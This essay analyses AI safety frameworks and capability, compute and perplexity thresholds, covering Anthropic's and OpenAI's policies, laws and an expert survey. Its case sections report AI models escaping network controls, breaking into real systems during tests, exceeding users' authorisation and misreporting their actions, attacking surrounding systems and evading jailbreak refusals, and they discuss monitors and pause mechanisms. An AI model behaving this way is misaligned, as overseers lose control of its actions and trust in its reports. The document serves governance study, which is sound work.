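Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy, saying that capability thresholds had proved more ambiguous than it expected. The new version still has thresholds, but gives a larger role to Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set goals for the company's safety work, and to Risk Reports, which estimate the combined risk from all its released models.

Relying on risk reports avoids a sudden change in duties at a threshold nobody can measure. But a threshold's ambiguity justifies replacing it only if the replacement is easier to judge, and a long argument about overall risk may not be.

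In April 2026, Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of the reports. The trust helps choose Anthropic's board and has no financial stake in the company. The new power partly addresses the problem, but how much depends on how often the trust uses it.

### The change to Anthropic's promise to pause

The rewrite also weakened a promise to pause development if Anthropic couldn't provide adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in February 2026 that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*, Anthropic argues that the world ends up less safe if one company stops while its rivals race ahead.

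This argument is reasonable for a company acting alone. If Anthropic stopped for three months and a less careful rival overtook it, the most capable model would arrive at about the same time, but the rival would control it.

But every company can make the same argument. Suppose five developers each promise to pause only if they have a significant lead over all the others. At most one can have such a lead, so at least four are free to continue. In a close race all five are free to continue, even though that is when companies are under the most pressure to cut corners.

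In April, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it considers it appropriate. Any company can do that, and it doesn't replace a duty to pause.

OpenAI has a more limited exception. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, but only if the overall level of risk doesn't increase. OpenAI itself judges whether this condition is met.

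### How Astra reached Critical

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out the Critical level for Astra. By 1 September it had enough evidence to say that the model met the threshold.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that became public more recently. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model that OpenAI had rated High, and found two previously unknown flaws during the test. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a well-defended browser and took full control of a well-defended operating system.

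This is much stronger evidence than in the earlier cases, because the model did the kind of thing the threshold describes. Deciding whether it met the threshold still takes some judgement, because the threshold refers to "many" well-defended critical systems, and the examples OpenAI published mostly involve browsers and one operating system.

Because the Critical level also covers development, OpenAI paused any work with Astra that didn't meet its stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model with tools. OpenAI expects staff to pause an activity if it triggers a highest-priority alert that they can't show to be a false alarm within 30 minutes. The company also added a compulsory alignment test, which checks whether the model behaves as its developers intend, before more of its staff could use Astra. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling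 risks* (2026), this may be the first public example of a leading company slowing a model specifically because of cyber risk.

OpenAI began the release on 3 September, about four weeks after its first warning, whereas Anthropic had seven months between its plan for ASL-3 and its activation. The safeguards for the most dangerous level therefore had the least preparation time.

### Were Astra's safeguards strong enough?

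In tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through fell almost fivefold, from 41% to 8.5%. But if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker with eight different jailbreaks would still have about an even chance of getting at least one answer. OpenAI also uses classifiers, which may catch many of the requests that the model fails to refuse.

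OpenAI also tested whether models would attack surrounding systems instead of doing a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests that simulated the original benchmark, and Astra never did. If there were 100 such tests, Astra's true rate could be as high as about 3%, which matters for a model that carries out millions of tasks.

Outside tests were less reassuring. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 to carry out unauthorised attacks on a simulated software supply chain, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The institute said Astra did so in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%. The tests used a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, so they don't show how the released product behaves. But they show that a company's own alignment tests can miss behaviour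 that a different test brings out, which is a good reason to require outside testing before a company decides that a Critical model is safe enough.

OpenAI at first limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that in November the company released GPT-6 Cyber, a more specialised model that it also rated Critical, to a few approved customers. OpenAI's researchers had used the model to find 81 serious flaws in Firefox, which the browser's maker has begun to fix. Critical is therefore not a red line in practice, and a ban at that level would have deprived defenders of these discoveries. But without a ban, everyone depends on OpenAI to choose its customers well.

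### Risks before release

Most of the safeguards in these cases were designed to protect the public from a released product. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test, and OpenAI later concluded that the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the breach.

OpenAI's High level for cyberattacks already required safeguards before large-scale use inside the company, but that requirement didn't cover tests. The Critical level covers development, but only after the company has decided that a model may be Critical, and a model can train for weeks before then. Caputo and colleagues propose provisional tiers, which would help because developers would have to assign one before training starts.

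OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a similar gap. It applies to the company's released models and covers internal use in only some cases, for risks from a model that evades oversight.

After the July breach, OpenAI held back several kinds of work, but only some of the delays came from a threshold:

| What OpenAI held back | Main reason | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning (training by reward) on models meant for release | The July breach | Two weeks |
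| Work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules | The possible Critical rating | Until each piece of work met the rules |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The breach and the possible rating | Until 28 August |
| Training and testing of its most capable models | A model that got past network controls on 20 September | 11 days |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Alignment tests | Past the planned date in October |

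The 11-day figure comes from IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on OpenAI's later account. In that incident, an agent in training that was supposed to have no internet access reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. The monitoring was quick enough, but OpenAI took much longer to decide to stop the run than the half-hour it had set in August for its most serious alerts.

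OpenAI has since built a system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a command to stop. This will help, though most of the delay in September came before anyone stopped the run. Pausing a run automatically unless someone intervenes would save more time.

Anthropic, by contrast, said in August that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). This claim is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's discovery that its models had broken into real systems during tests, which Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports. Anthropic later delayed the first stage of training for new models by six weeks, and said the delay was unrelated to any security incident.

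### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a company holding back a finished model past its planned release date. OpenAI had intended to launch it in October 2026, but internal tests found that the model sometimes went beyond what users had authorised and didn't accurately report what it had done. OpenAI did not include a capability threshold among its reasons for holding the model back.

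*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points. Jain also said that OpenAI wanted the model to be more persistent on difficult tasks, but that this made it more likely to do something it had no permission to do.

A threshold may still have contributed indirectly. OpenAI counts alignment among the safeguards that a model with Critical cyber abilities needs. If GPT-6.1 Astra was at least as good at hacking as its predecessor, which seems likely, poor alignment would have made the requirements for that level harder to meet. However, OpenAI hasn't given this as its reason.

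The case shows a limit of tiers based on capability. Abilities usually grow from one model to the next, so a developer can expect a new model to belong in at least the same tier as the last. But behaviour can get worse. OpenAI had called the first Astra its most aligned model to date, and the next version was more deceptive. A developer therefore has to test the behaviour of every version, even if its tier hasn't changed.

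OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no threshold for these problems, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports alignment tests and preparedness assessments in separate chapters. A company could publish a limit for behaviour too, such as the largest acceptable share of tasks in which a model exceeds its permissions. It would need to fix the set of tests as well, because otherwise it could meet the limit by choosing easier tasks.

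### Safety cases and reviews at each stage

OpenAI has begun to add checks that don't depend on a model reaching a threshold. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a leading model. Ideally these would be safety cases, like those nuclear operators write. OpenAI calls this an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

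OpenAI's guidelines recommend keeping records that a model can't alter, attacking the company's own test environments to find weaknesses, and automatically pausing a run when monitoring detects serious misbehaviour. They also recommend tracking how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and blocking further progress if this exceeds a set limit. A model that recognises tests may behave well only during them, which would make its other test results unreliable. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not use inside the company or release.

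In November, OpenAI described a wider system that requires a safety review before a model moves to each new stage, from research to internal use to release. This closes much of the gap that the July breach exposed, because the reviews happen at known points and don't depend on someone first noticing that a model has become dangerous.

Reviews can't replace thresholds, though, because reviewers without a fixed standard may approve almost anything, especially when a launch is close. The two work better together, so that the company must check a model at set stages and apply safeguards as strong as the model's tier requires.

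OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework to cover training as well as release. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* argues that the bigger test will be whether the new version makes the emergency safeguards permanent. No new version was publicly known by the start of December 2026, and OpenAI still used the existing levels to rate GPT-6 Cyber in November. Until OpenAI writes the emergency safeguards into the framework, it can relax them more easily than it could a published requirement.

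### Who checks the companies' decisions?

In each case, the company ran or commissioned the tests, chose the tier and decided whether the safeguards were good enough. *All the Lab's AI Safety Plans*, a comparison of companies' policies in 2025, shows that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI assigned the main reviews to their own committees, boards or trusts.

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, just before Astra reached the highest level of the framework. OpenAI denies this and says the team remains, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026).

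OpenAI has since invited staff from four outside organisations to assess its safety work from inside the company. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September that such assessors would have "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the actual access is much narrower. She says only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal messages.

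OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Some limits are understandable, since internal messages contain trade secrets and private information. But conversations with employees matter a great deal, because an employee may know things that the final score in a test report doesn't show, such as that the company ran the test three times or changed a safeguard's requirements the week before.

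Outside checks would be more useful if all companies faced the same thresholds. OpenAI says it decided on its September pause without knowing whether its rivals had comparable standards. It cites the competitive disadvantage of pausing as a reason for the industry-wide thresholds it proposed in November. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that the proposal leaves open who would enforce them.

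The measurements would also need to improve. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that companies' perplexity scores are hard to compare and that they miss improvements from methods such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its published scores with its own internal code, so nobody outside the company can verify them.

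## Should training compute have thresholds, and how many?

Before training a model, a developer can calculate how many operations (single additions or multiplications) the training will take, because it has to book the chips in advance. Nobody can test the model's skill at biology until the model exists. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter (one of the adjustable numbers inside a model) for each token (a word or part of a word) of training data. If the invented company trains a model with 200 billion parameters on 25 trillion tokens, the total is about 3 × 10²⁵ operations.

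The same figure can also be calculated from the hardware. If each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieves 40% of that in practice, the run would take 10,000 chips about 87 days. An inspector who doubts the company's figure can compare it with the cloud provider's bills without seeing the model.

### The lines in law

Current and past rules put the lines at 10²³, 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations:

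| Rule | Training compute | What the developer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission guidelines on general-purpose models | More than 10²³, if the model can generate text, speech, images or video | Document the model, summarise its training data and adopt a copyright policy |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | More than 10²⁵ | Notify the Commission, test the model, and assess and reduce its risks |
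| US executive order of 2023, rescinded in January 2025 | More than 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | Report training plans, security measures and safety test results to the government |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ | Publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents; with revenue above $500 million, also publish a safety framework |
| New York's RAISE Act, after its amendments | More than 10²⁶, with revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents |

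Neither European threshold settles a model's classification by itself. The lower one is only an indicator that a model is general-purpose, so a model above it that only transcribes speech doesn't count. Above the higher one, 10²⁵, the Commission presumes that a model poses systemic risk, but the developer may argue that it doesn't. The Commission can also designate a model below the higher threshold if its capabilities or reach are comparable to those of models above it. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10²⁵, so the notice may be due well before training ends.

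### One line or two?

A compute threshold, like any other, is worth having only if crossing it triggers a different action. Both European thresholds meet this condition, because crossing one requires documentation and crossing the other requires testing.

The cost of training helps to explain why a regulator might want both. Suppose a chip like the ones above costs $2 an hour, a notification costs the developer $10,000 and an outside audit costs $1 million:

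| Training compute | Cost of the computing | Notification, as a share of that cost | Audit, as a share of that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | $140,000 | 7% | About 700% |
| 10²⁵ | $14 million | 0.07% | 7% |
| 10²⁶ | $140 million | 0.007% | 0.7% |

If the only threshold were 10²³ operations, a required audit would cost small developers seven times as much as the computing. Raising it to 10²⁶ would mean that the developer of a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations didn't have to notify the government, even though a notice would cost almost nothing. Requiring notification above a low threshold and audits above a high one avoids both problems, and the regulator can see from the notices which developers are approaching the high threshold.

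A third general threshold is harder to justify. A regulator might require a light review at 10²⁵ and a full audit at 10²⁶, but after the review it knows something about what the model can do and can use that to decide whether to order the audit.

### Lower lines for specialised models

The rescinded executive order set its compute threshold for biological models a thousand times lower than its general threshold, because only a small part of a general model's training is on biology. If gene and protein sequences make up 0.1% of the data for a 10²⁶-operation run, training on them takes 10²³ operations, as many as training a specialised model at the lower threshold.

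The weakness was the word "primarily" in the order's definition of these models. A developer could train a model with 10²⁵ operations on data that was 49% biological sequences. The model would spend 4.9 × 10²⁴ operations on those sequences, 49 times the lower threshold, but that threshold wouldn't apply. A better rule would count the operations spent on biological sequences, whatever else the model learned from.

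This approach works best where a kind of data is closely tied to a danger. It would be much less useful for cyberattacks, since models learn to build servers and to break into them from mostly the same code.

### Adding a test of company size

California and New York combine compute with revenue, so their heaviest duties fall on companies that can afford them. Anthropic has proposed a somewhat different test for a federal law. It would cover a developer of very large models with yearly AI revenue above $500 million or yearly AI research spending above $1 billion, according to a law firm's summary, Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

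The two tests give different results for some companies. Suppose each of these has trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, and that this counts as "very large":

| Company | California's test for large developers | Anthropic's test |
|---|---|---|
| AI company earning $3 billion from AI | Covered | Covered |
| Start-up with no revenue that spends $2 billion on AI research | Not covered | Covered |
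| Retailer earning $50 billion, with $5 million from AI and $300 million of AI research | Covered | Not covered |
| Small company earning $20 million and spending $200 million on AI research | Not covered | Not covered |

Anthropic's spending condition covers a well-funded laboratory that trains a dangerous model before it sells anything, which a revenue test alone would miss. California's test handles the retailer better, since the retailer can afford to write a safety framework. A legislature could cover both companies by using total revenue and keeping the spending condition.

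The small company is harder to deal with. Its model is as large as the others and could be as dangerous, particularly if it publishes the weights. California leaves some duties in place for such developers, including reports on new models and on serious incidents. That seems the better arrangement, because a company's size is a reasonable basis for deciding how much paperwork it has to produce but a poor one for deciding whether anyone should examine its model.

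### Compute as a first filter

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue that regulators should use training compute to pick out models that deserve a closer look. This would start with notification, followed by evaluations and risk assessments, whose results can inform the choice of safeguards. They accept that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk and argue that regulators shouldn't use it alone to decide which safeguards a model needs.

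Suppose developers release 1,000 models in a year, of which 20 are above a compute line. Five of the 1,000 are dangerous, and four of those are above the line. A regulator that tests only the 20 will find four of the five. To find the last one through testing, it would have to test another 980 models, 49 times as many. It would do better to look for that model in other ways, such as following up surprising benchmark scores. The Commission's power to designate models below its line allows for this.

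Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, is far more sceptical. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she asks whether more compute changes a model's risk profile at any point. She concludes that existing thresholds are short-sighted, because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and because people overestimate how well they can predict which abilities will appear at a given scale.

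Similar doubts contributed to the defeat of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024), a legal article, reports that the bill used a compute threshold to define frontier models and that the governor vetoed it. He objected that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

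A compute threshold works as a filter as long as dangerous models are much more common above it than below it. In the example, one in five models above the line is dangerous, compared with one in 980 below it. Hooker is right that nothing special happens at 10²⁵ operations, but the filter doesn't require a sudden jump in danger there. Her criticism is much stronger against a law that imposes heavy duties based on compute alone. It would also be a good reason to reject the filter if small models became dangerous about as often as large ones.

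### How a fixed line wears down

Better training methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability. If the amount falls threefold a year, a capability that takes 10²⁵ operations today will take about 4 × 10²³ in three years. If it falls sixfold a year, it will take only about 5 × 10²²:

| Years from now | Threefold fall each year | Sixfold fall each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
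| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²³ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²³ | 4.6 × 10²² |

A model that Europe now presumes to be a systemic risk would drop below even the 10²³ indicator in about two years and seven months at the faster rate, or a little over four years at the slower rate.

Developers keep training larger models. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that the time needed to build large data centres will slow the growth of companies' total computing power, but that leading laboratories may still increase the compute in their training runs fivefold a year. Suppose training runs grow at that rate and the largest today uses 10²⁷ operations. A developer three years behind would now be using 8 × 10²⁴, just below Europe's higher threshold of 10²⁵. Next year it would use 4 × 10²⁵, well over the threshold, while still being three years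 behind the leader.

Over time, a fixed threshold therefore applies to more companies but also misses more models with the capability it was meant to catch. Moving the threshold can't fix both problems. To keep up with the largest models, a regulator would have to raise it fivefold a year, from 10²⁵ to about 1.3 × 10²⁷ after three years. To keep catching the same capability, the regulator would have to lower it threefold a year, to about 4 × 10²³ over the same period. The first threshold would then be more than 3,000 times the second.

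Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on what the regulator is worried about. It should fall if the worry is a known danger, such as help with an existing virus, and rise if the worry is abilities that no model has had before, since those are most likely to appear first in the largest models. Covering both worries is a better reason for having two thresholds than the cost of audits. The lower one could fall over time and trigger a short test for known dangers, while the upper one could rise and trigger a broad search for new ones.

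The lower line can't fall forever, though. After six years of threefold annual gains, training a model as capable as one trained with 10²⁵ operations today would cost about $19,000 at the chip prices assumed above. No regulator could inspect everyone able to afford that, so protection would have to come from other measures, such as vaccines or better-defended computers.

The legal article recommends that every compute threshold come with a way to update it. The Commission can change the European thresholds without a new act of parliament. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the state's definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can make them. That process is slow, given that the right threshold may change threefold in a year.

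A threshold stated in dollars has a different fault, because cheaper computing can exempt a model without changing what it can do. SB 1047 would have covered new models only if their training took more than 10²⁶ operations and the computing cost more than $100 million. At $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10²⁶ operations costs $140 million. At half that price, the same run would cost $70 million and fall outside the bill.

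### Compute that is hard to count

Lawmakers first wrote these thresholds when developers improved models mainly by scaling up pretraining. Developers now also use reinforcement learning (training by reward) and distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers), and they let models reason for longer when answering.

Reinforcement learning counts towards California's threshold, but someone has to decide which of its operations to count. The model generates many attempts at each task and may train on only some of them. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on one takes about six. If the model trains on a quarter of the tokens it generates, generation uses more than half of the compute.

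Suppose a developer uses 6 × 10²⁵ operations for pretraining and 5 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, just over the 10²⁶ threshold. If the developer doesn't count the operations used to generate the model's attempts during reinforcement learning, the total drops to about 8 × 10²⁵ and the law doesn't apply. Regulators should count these attempts, including the failed ones, because the model couldn't have learned without them.

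**Distillation** is a larger gap. Suppose a model with 500 billion parameters generates a trillion tokens, and a developer trains a smaller model of about 83 billion parameters on them ten times over. The training takes 5 × 10²⁴ operations, and generating the text takes another 10²⁴. The EU's AI Act counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, so the total is 6 × 10²⁴, still below the 10²⁵ threshold. But the smaller model also benefits from the larger model's training, which may have taken 100 times as much compute and doesn't count.

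Adding the larger model's whole training run to the smaller model's total would go too far, because a small company that used a few thousand of the larger model's answers would count as a frontier developer. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislators passed in 2025 instead covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation itself cost more than $5 million in computing. This would catch serious attempts to copy a frontier model, at least until distillation became cheaper.

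**Compute used to run a model** doesn't count toward its training total. A customer who lets a model reason for a hundred times longer may get answers it couldn't otherwise produce, and the developer can't know before training how much compute its customers will use. Regulators have to account for this by testing the model with a large amount of compute, rather than by adjusting the training threshold.

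### OpenAI's proposal to measure perplexity

A threshold on a model's general capability would avoid some of these problems, because a model wouldn't fall below it just by being trained more efficiently. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed using perplexity for this purpose. Jakub Pachocki set out the idea in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November, and Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, made it part of a wider plan in *People must remain in control of the future* on 30 November.

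To measure perplexity, a developer shows a model text that it hasn't seen in training and records the probability that the model gives to each next token. Better predictions mean lower perplexity. OpenAI reports the logarithm. Assuming that this is the natural logarithm, as is usual, the scores convert to a typical probability for the correct token:

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What OpenAI associates with the score |
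|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation (GPT-3.5) |
| 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning (GPT-4) |
| 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Further transformative abilities, not yet known |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a limit that none of them will cross until people can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Further limits would follow. One example he gives of the progress required is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out.

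Altman and Brockman adopt these successive thresholds and use perplexity alongside other evaluations. They also propose limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, even if it is perfectly aligned, because people may be unable to control something they can't understand. These limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve.

None of them gives a number for the first threshold or says how many there should be. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Pachocki's proposal doesn't specify the safety milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. Altman and Brockman's focus on monitoring narrows this down a little. But without a figure, a developer can't tell whether its next model would cross the threshold. Companies will also find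 it harder to agree on a figure once they know whose model it would stop.

The scores don't give an obvious place to set a threshold either. Predictions improved as new abilities appeared, but the scores don't show which abilities will appear next. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which scores.

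### Can different companies' scores be compared?

Companies split text into tokens differently, which changes a model's log-perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000-byte passage equally well. One splits it into 250 tokens and has a log-perplexity of 0.80 per token. The other splits it into 200 longer tokens, so its log-perplexity is 1.00 per token, which would make it look worse than GPT-3.5.

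Dividing by the passage's length in bytes instead of the number of tokens removes this difference. Both models then score about 0.29 bits per byte. Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft AI, suggested that companies might need to report bits per byte for this reason.

They would also need to use the same text. OpenAI's published scores come from its own internal code, and a model's score on that code depends partly on how much similar code it has seen. Microsoft has shown that a comparison is possible. With OpenAI's permission, it ran its MAI-2 Base model on the same test, and the model scored 0.819, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. But Microsoft already used the same tokens as OpenAI, and Suleyman called its access to the test data a special case.

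A neutral organisation could run every company's model on a collection of recent text. It would have to keep the text secret, because a developer could otherwise train on it or avoid training on anything like it. Developers may be more tempted to avoid it, because under a perplexity limit, unlike on most tests, they would gain by making their models look worse at prediction. A developer could do this by leaving one kind of text out of the training data and relying on later training to restore the ability that mattered.

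### What perplexity misses

The more serious problem is that perplexity measures only pretraining, so it misses the gains from step-by-step reasoning. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. OpenAI could have made all the progress between those two models without crossing any threshold set below both scores.

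Adding other evaluations, as Altman and Brockman propose, would help if a model crossed the threshold by failing *either* kind of test. If it had to fail both, a company could keep the model's perplexity just above the limit while improving its reasoning.

Perplexity also has a floor, because some text is impossible to predict, but nobody knows where that floor is. A fall in OpenAI's score from 0.80 to 0.70 would remove half of the avoidable error if the floor were 0.60, but only a fifth if it were 0.30. Pachocki expects smaller improvements to bring larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the floor. Thresholds should therefore be closer together at lower scores, but nobody knows how much closer.

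PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Google DeepMind researchers raised another objection, that a low perplexity score doesn't prove a model is accurate. That is true, but it matters less for risk thresholds, since a model can be wrong about many things and still be dangerous.

Even so, perplexity has an advantage over compute. A METR employee, speaking personally in a post Mowshowitz quoted, called it a much better measure than compute alone for slowing AI development, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. A perplexity threshold would register those gains, which a compute threshold would miss. However, a developer knows how much compute it will use before training starts, but can only forecast the model's perplexity. Regulators could use compute to decide which training runs to watch and perplexity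 to decide when to stop and test.

### Amodei's proposals

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a plan on the same day Altman and Brockman published theirs. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law based on risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators working inside companies, speed limits on AI systems that build their successors, and control over the pace of frontier development.

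Amodei's plan includes thresholds but doesn't give values for them. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he prefers capability thresholds to caps on compute. A qualified agency would set them, and the government could block the training or deployment of a model that exceeded one without a matching improvement in safety. He also welcomed OpenAI's perplexity measure as a step towards a common yardstick.

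His speed limit needs a threshold of its own. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next frontier models, except for safety work. If nobody defines "much more capable", a company could avoid the wait by releasing five small improvements instead of one large one. The agency could prevent this by comparing each new model with the last one that completed a waiting period, so that small gains add up.

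The two plans differ most on who would enforce the thresholds. Amodei wants binding law, while Altman and Brockman want shared standards and, as InfoCom notes, leave the role of governments open. Voluntary standards could begin sooner, but a company that refused to join could overtake those that stopped at a threshold.

Some American legislators want a permanent limit instead of a series of thresholds that companies can pass. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI. The ban would be a red line on general capability, and a regulator would need to recognise a model about to cross it. Regulators cannot yet do this with training compute or perplexity, because nobody knows what value of either would indicate superintelligence.

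## Which designs do experts prefer?

Schuett and colleagues, from the OECD and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, ran the first survey on thresholds for advanced AI. They invited 379 people, of whom 268 belonged to the OECD's own network of AI experts and 111 were AI researchers outside it. Between mid-September and mid-October 2024, 166 of them took part, and the results came out in August 2025. The experts rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). These are the average scores for the statements on how to arrange thresholds:

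| Type of threshold | There should be ... | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | a threshold above which risk is unacceptable | 1.25 |
| Risk | a threshold below which risk is broadly acceptable | 0.91 |
| Risk | a duty between the two to keep risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) | 0.90 |
| Risk | a single threshold for unacceptable risks | −0.67 |
| Risk | two tiers, one for unacceptable and one for broadly acceptable risks | 0.02 |
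| Risk | more than two tiers | 0.50 |
| Risk | different thresholds for different harms | 1.22 |
| Capability | several tiers | 0.90 |
| Capability | different thresholds for different capabilities | 1.06 |
| Compute | a single threshold | −0.53 |
| Compute | at least two tiers | 0.24 |

The experts were surer about separating thresholds by harm and capability than about how many tiers to have. They supported different thresholds for harms such as deaths and economic damage almost as strongly as they supported having an upper limit. But the statement didn't specify what should happen when a model exceeds one of these thresholds. An expert who agreed with it could have meant a single limit that either harm can trigger, as in California's law, or separate limits with different consequences.

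### Why did "two tiers" score zero?

The experts supported an upper threshold, a lower threshold and the ALARP duty between them, which together make up the British two-threshold design. Yet on average they were neutral about "two tiers of risk thresholds, one for unacceptable and one for broadly acceptable risks". Any explanation is a guess, because Schuett and colleagues report the answers to each statement separately and don't show how each person answered across the statements.

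The likeliest explanation is the wording. The next statement on the list called for "more than two tiers", so many experts may have read "two tiers" as *exactly* two. Someone who wanted four thresholds could then support both an upper and a lower one and still reject "two tiers". An invented group of 100 experts shows how this could produce the scores:

| What they want | Number of experts | Score for "two tiers" | Score for "more than two tiers" |
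|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly two thresholds | 25 | 2 | −1 |
| More than two, strongly | 25 | −1 | 2 |
| More than two, mildly | 25 | −1 | 1 |
| No opinion | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.00 | 0.50 |

These averages almost match the real ones, although three-quarters of the group want at least two thresholds.

Experts may also have misunderstood "tier". An expert who thinks of a tier as a band might take "two tiers" to mean an acceptable band and an unacceptable band, with a single line between them. The British design has three bands, so supporters who read "tier" this way would reject "two tiers" and agree with "more than two". If many experts read the statements this way, the score of 0.50 partly reflects support for the British design, and citing it as support for four or five tiers would be a mistake.

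Fatigue probably explains less. About 160 people answered the first question, but only 114 to 120 answered each statement in the question on the number of thresholds, which was the seventh of 13. Some of those who stayed may have been tired, but they agreed strongly with having different thresholds for different harms, a statement that came two after "two tiers".

Many experts also had no firm view. For "two tiers", 9.3% answered "I don't know" and another 23.6% neither agreed nor disagreed. Neutral answers pull the average towards zero, but leaving them out would raise it only from 0.02 to about 0.03, so the experts who had an opinion must have been almost evenly split.

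The low score for a single risk threshold is ambiguous too. Some experts may have objected to having too few tiers because they wanted a lower threshold as well. Others may have wanted only an upper limit, but set separately for deaths and financial losses rather than on a common scale.

A future survey could avoid these problems by asking experts to choose one of three or four complete schemes that specify the action each threshold triggers.

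### Compute, open models and the private sector

The scores on the number of compute thresholds are even harder to interpret, because someone who opposes compute thresholds would reject both one and two. The experts' average score for having any compute thresholds was only 0.28, and no other statement divided them more. Nearly 38% were neutral or didn't know about having at least two.

Schuett and colleagues also compared people who worked in the private sector with everyone else. These were the largest differences:

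| Statement | Private sector | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Use compute thresholds to pick out systems for further scrutiny | −0.17 | 0.79 |
| Have separate thresholds for open models | −0.42 | 0.52 |
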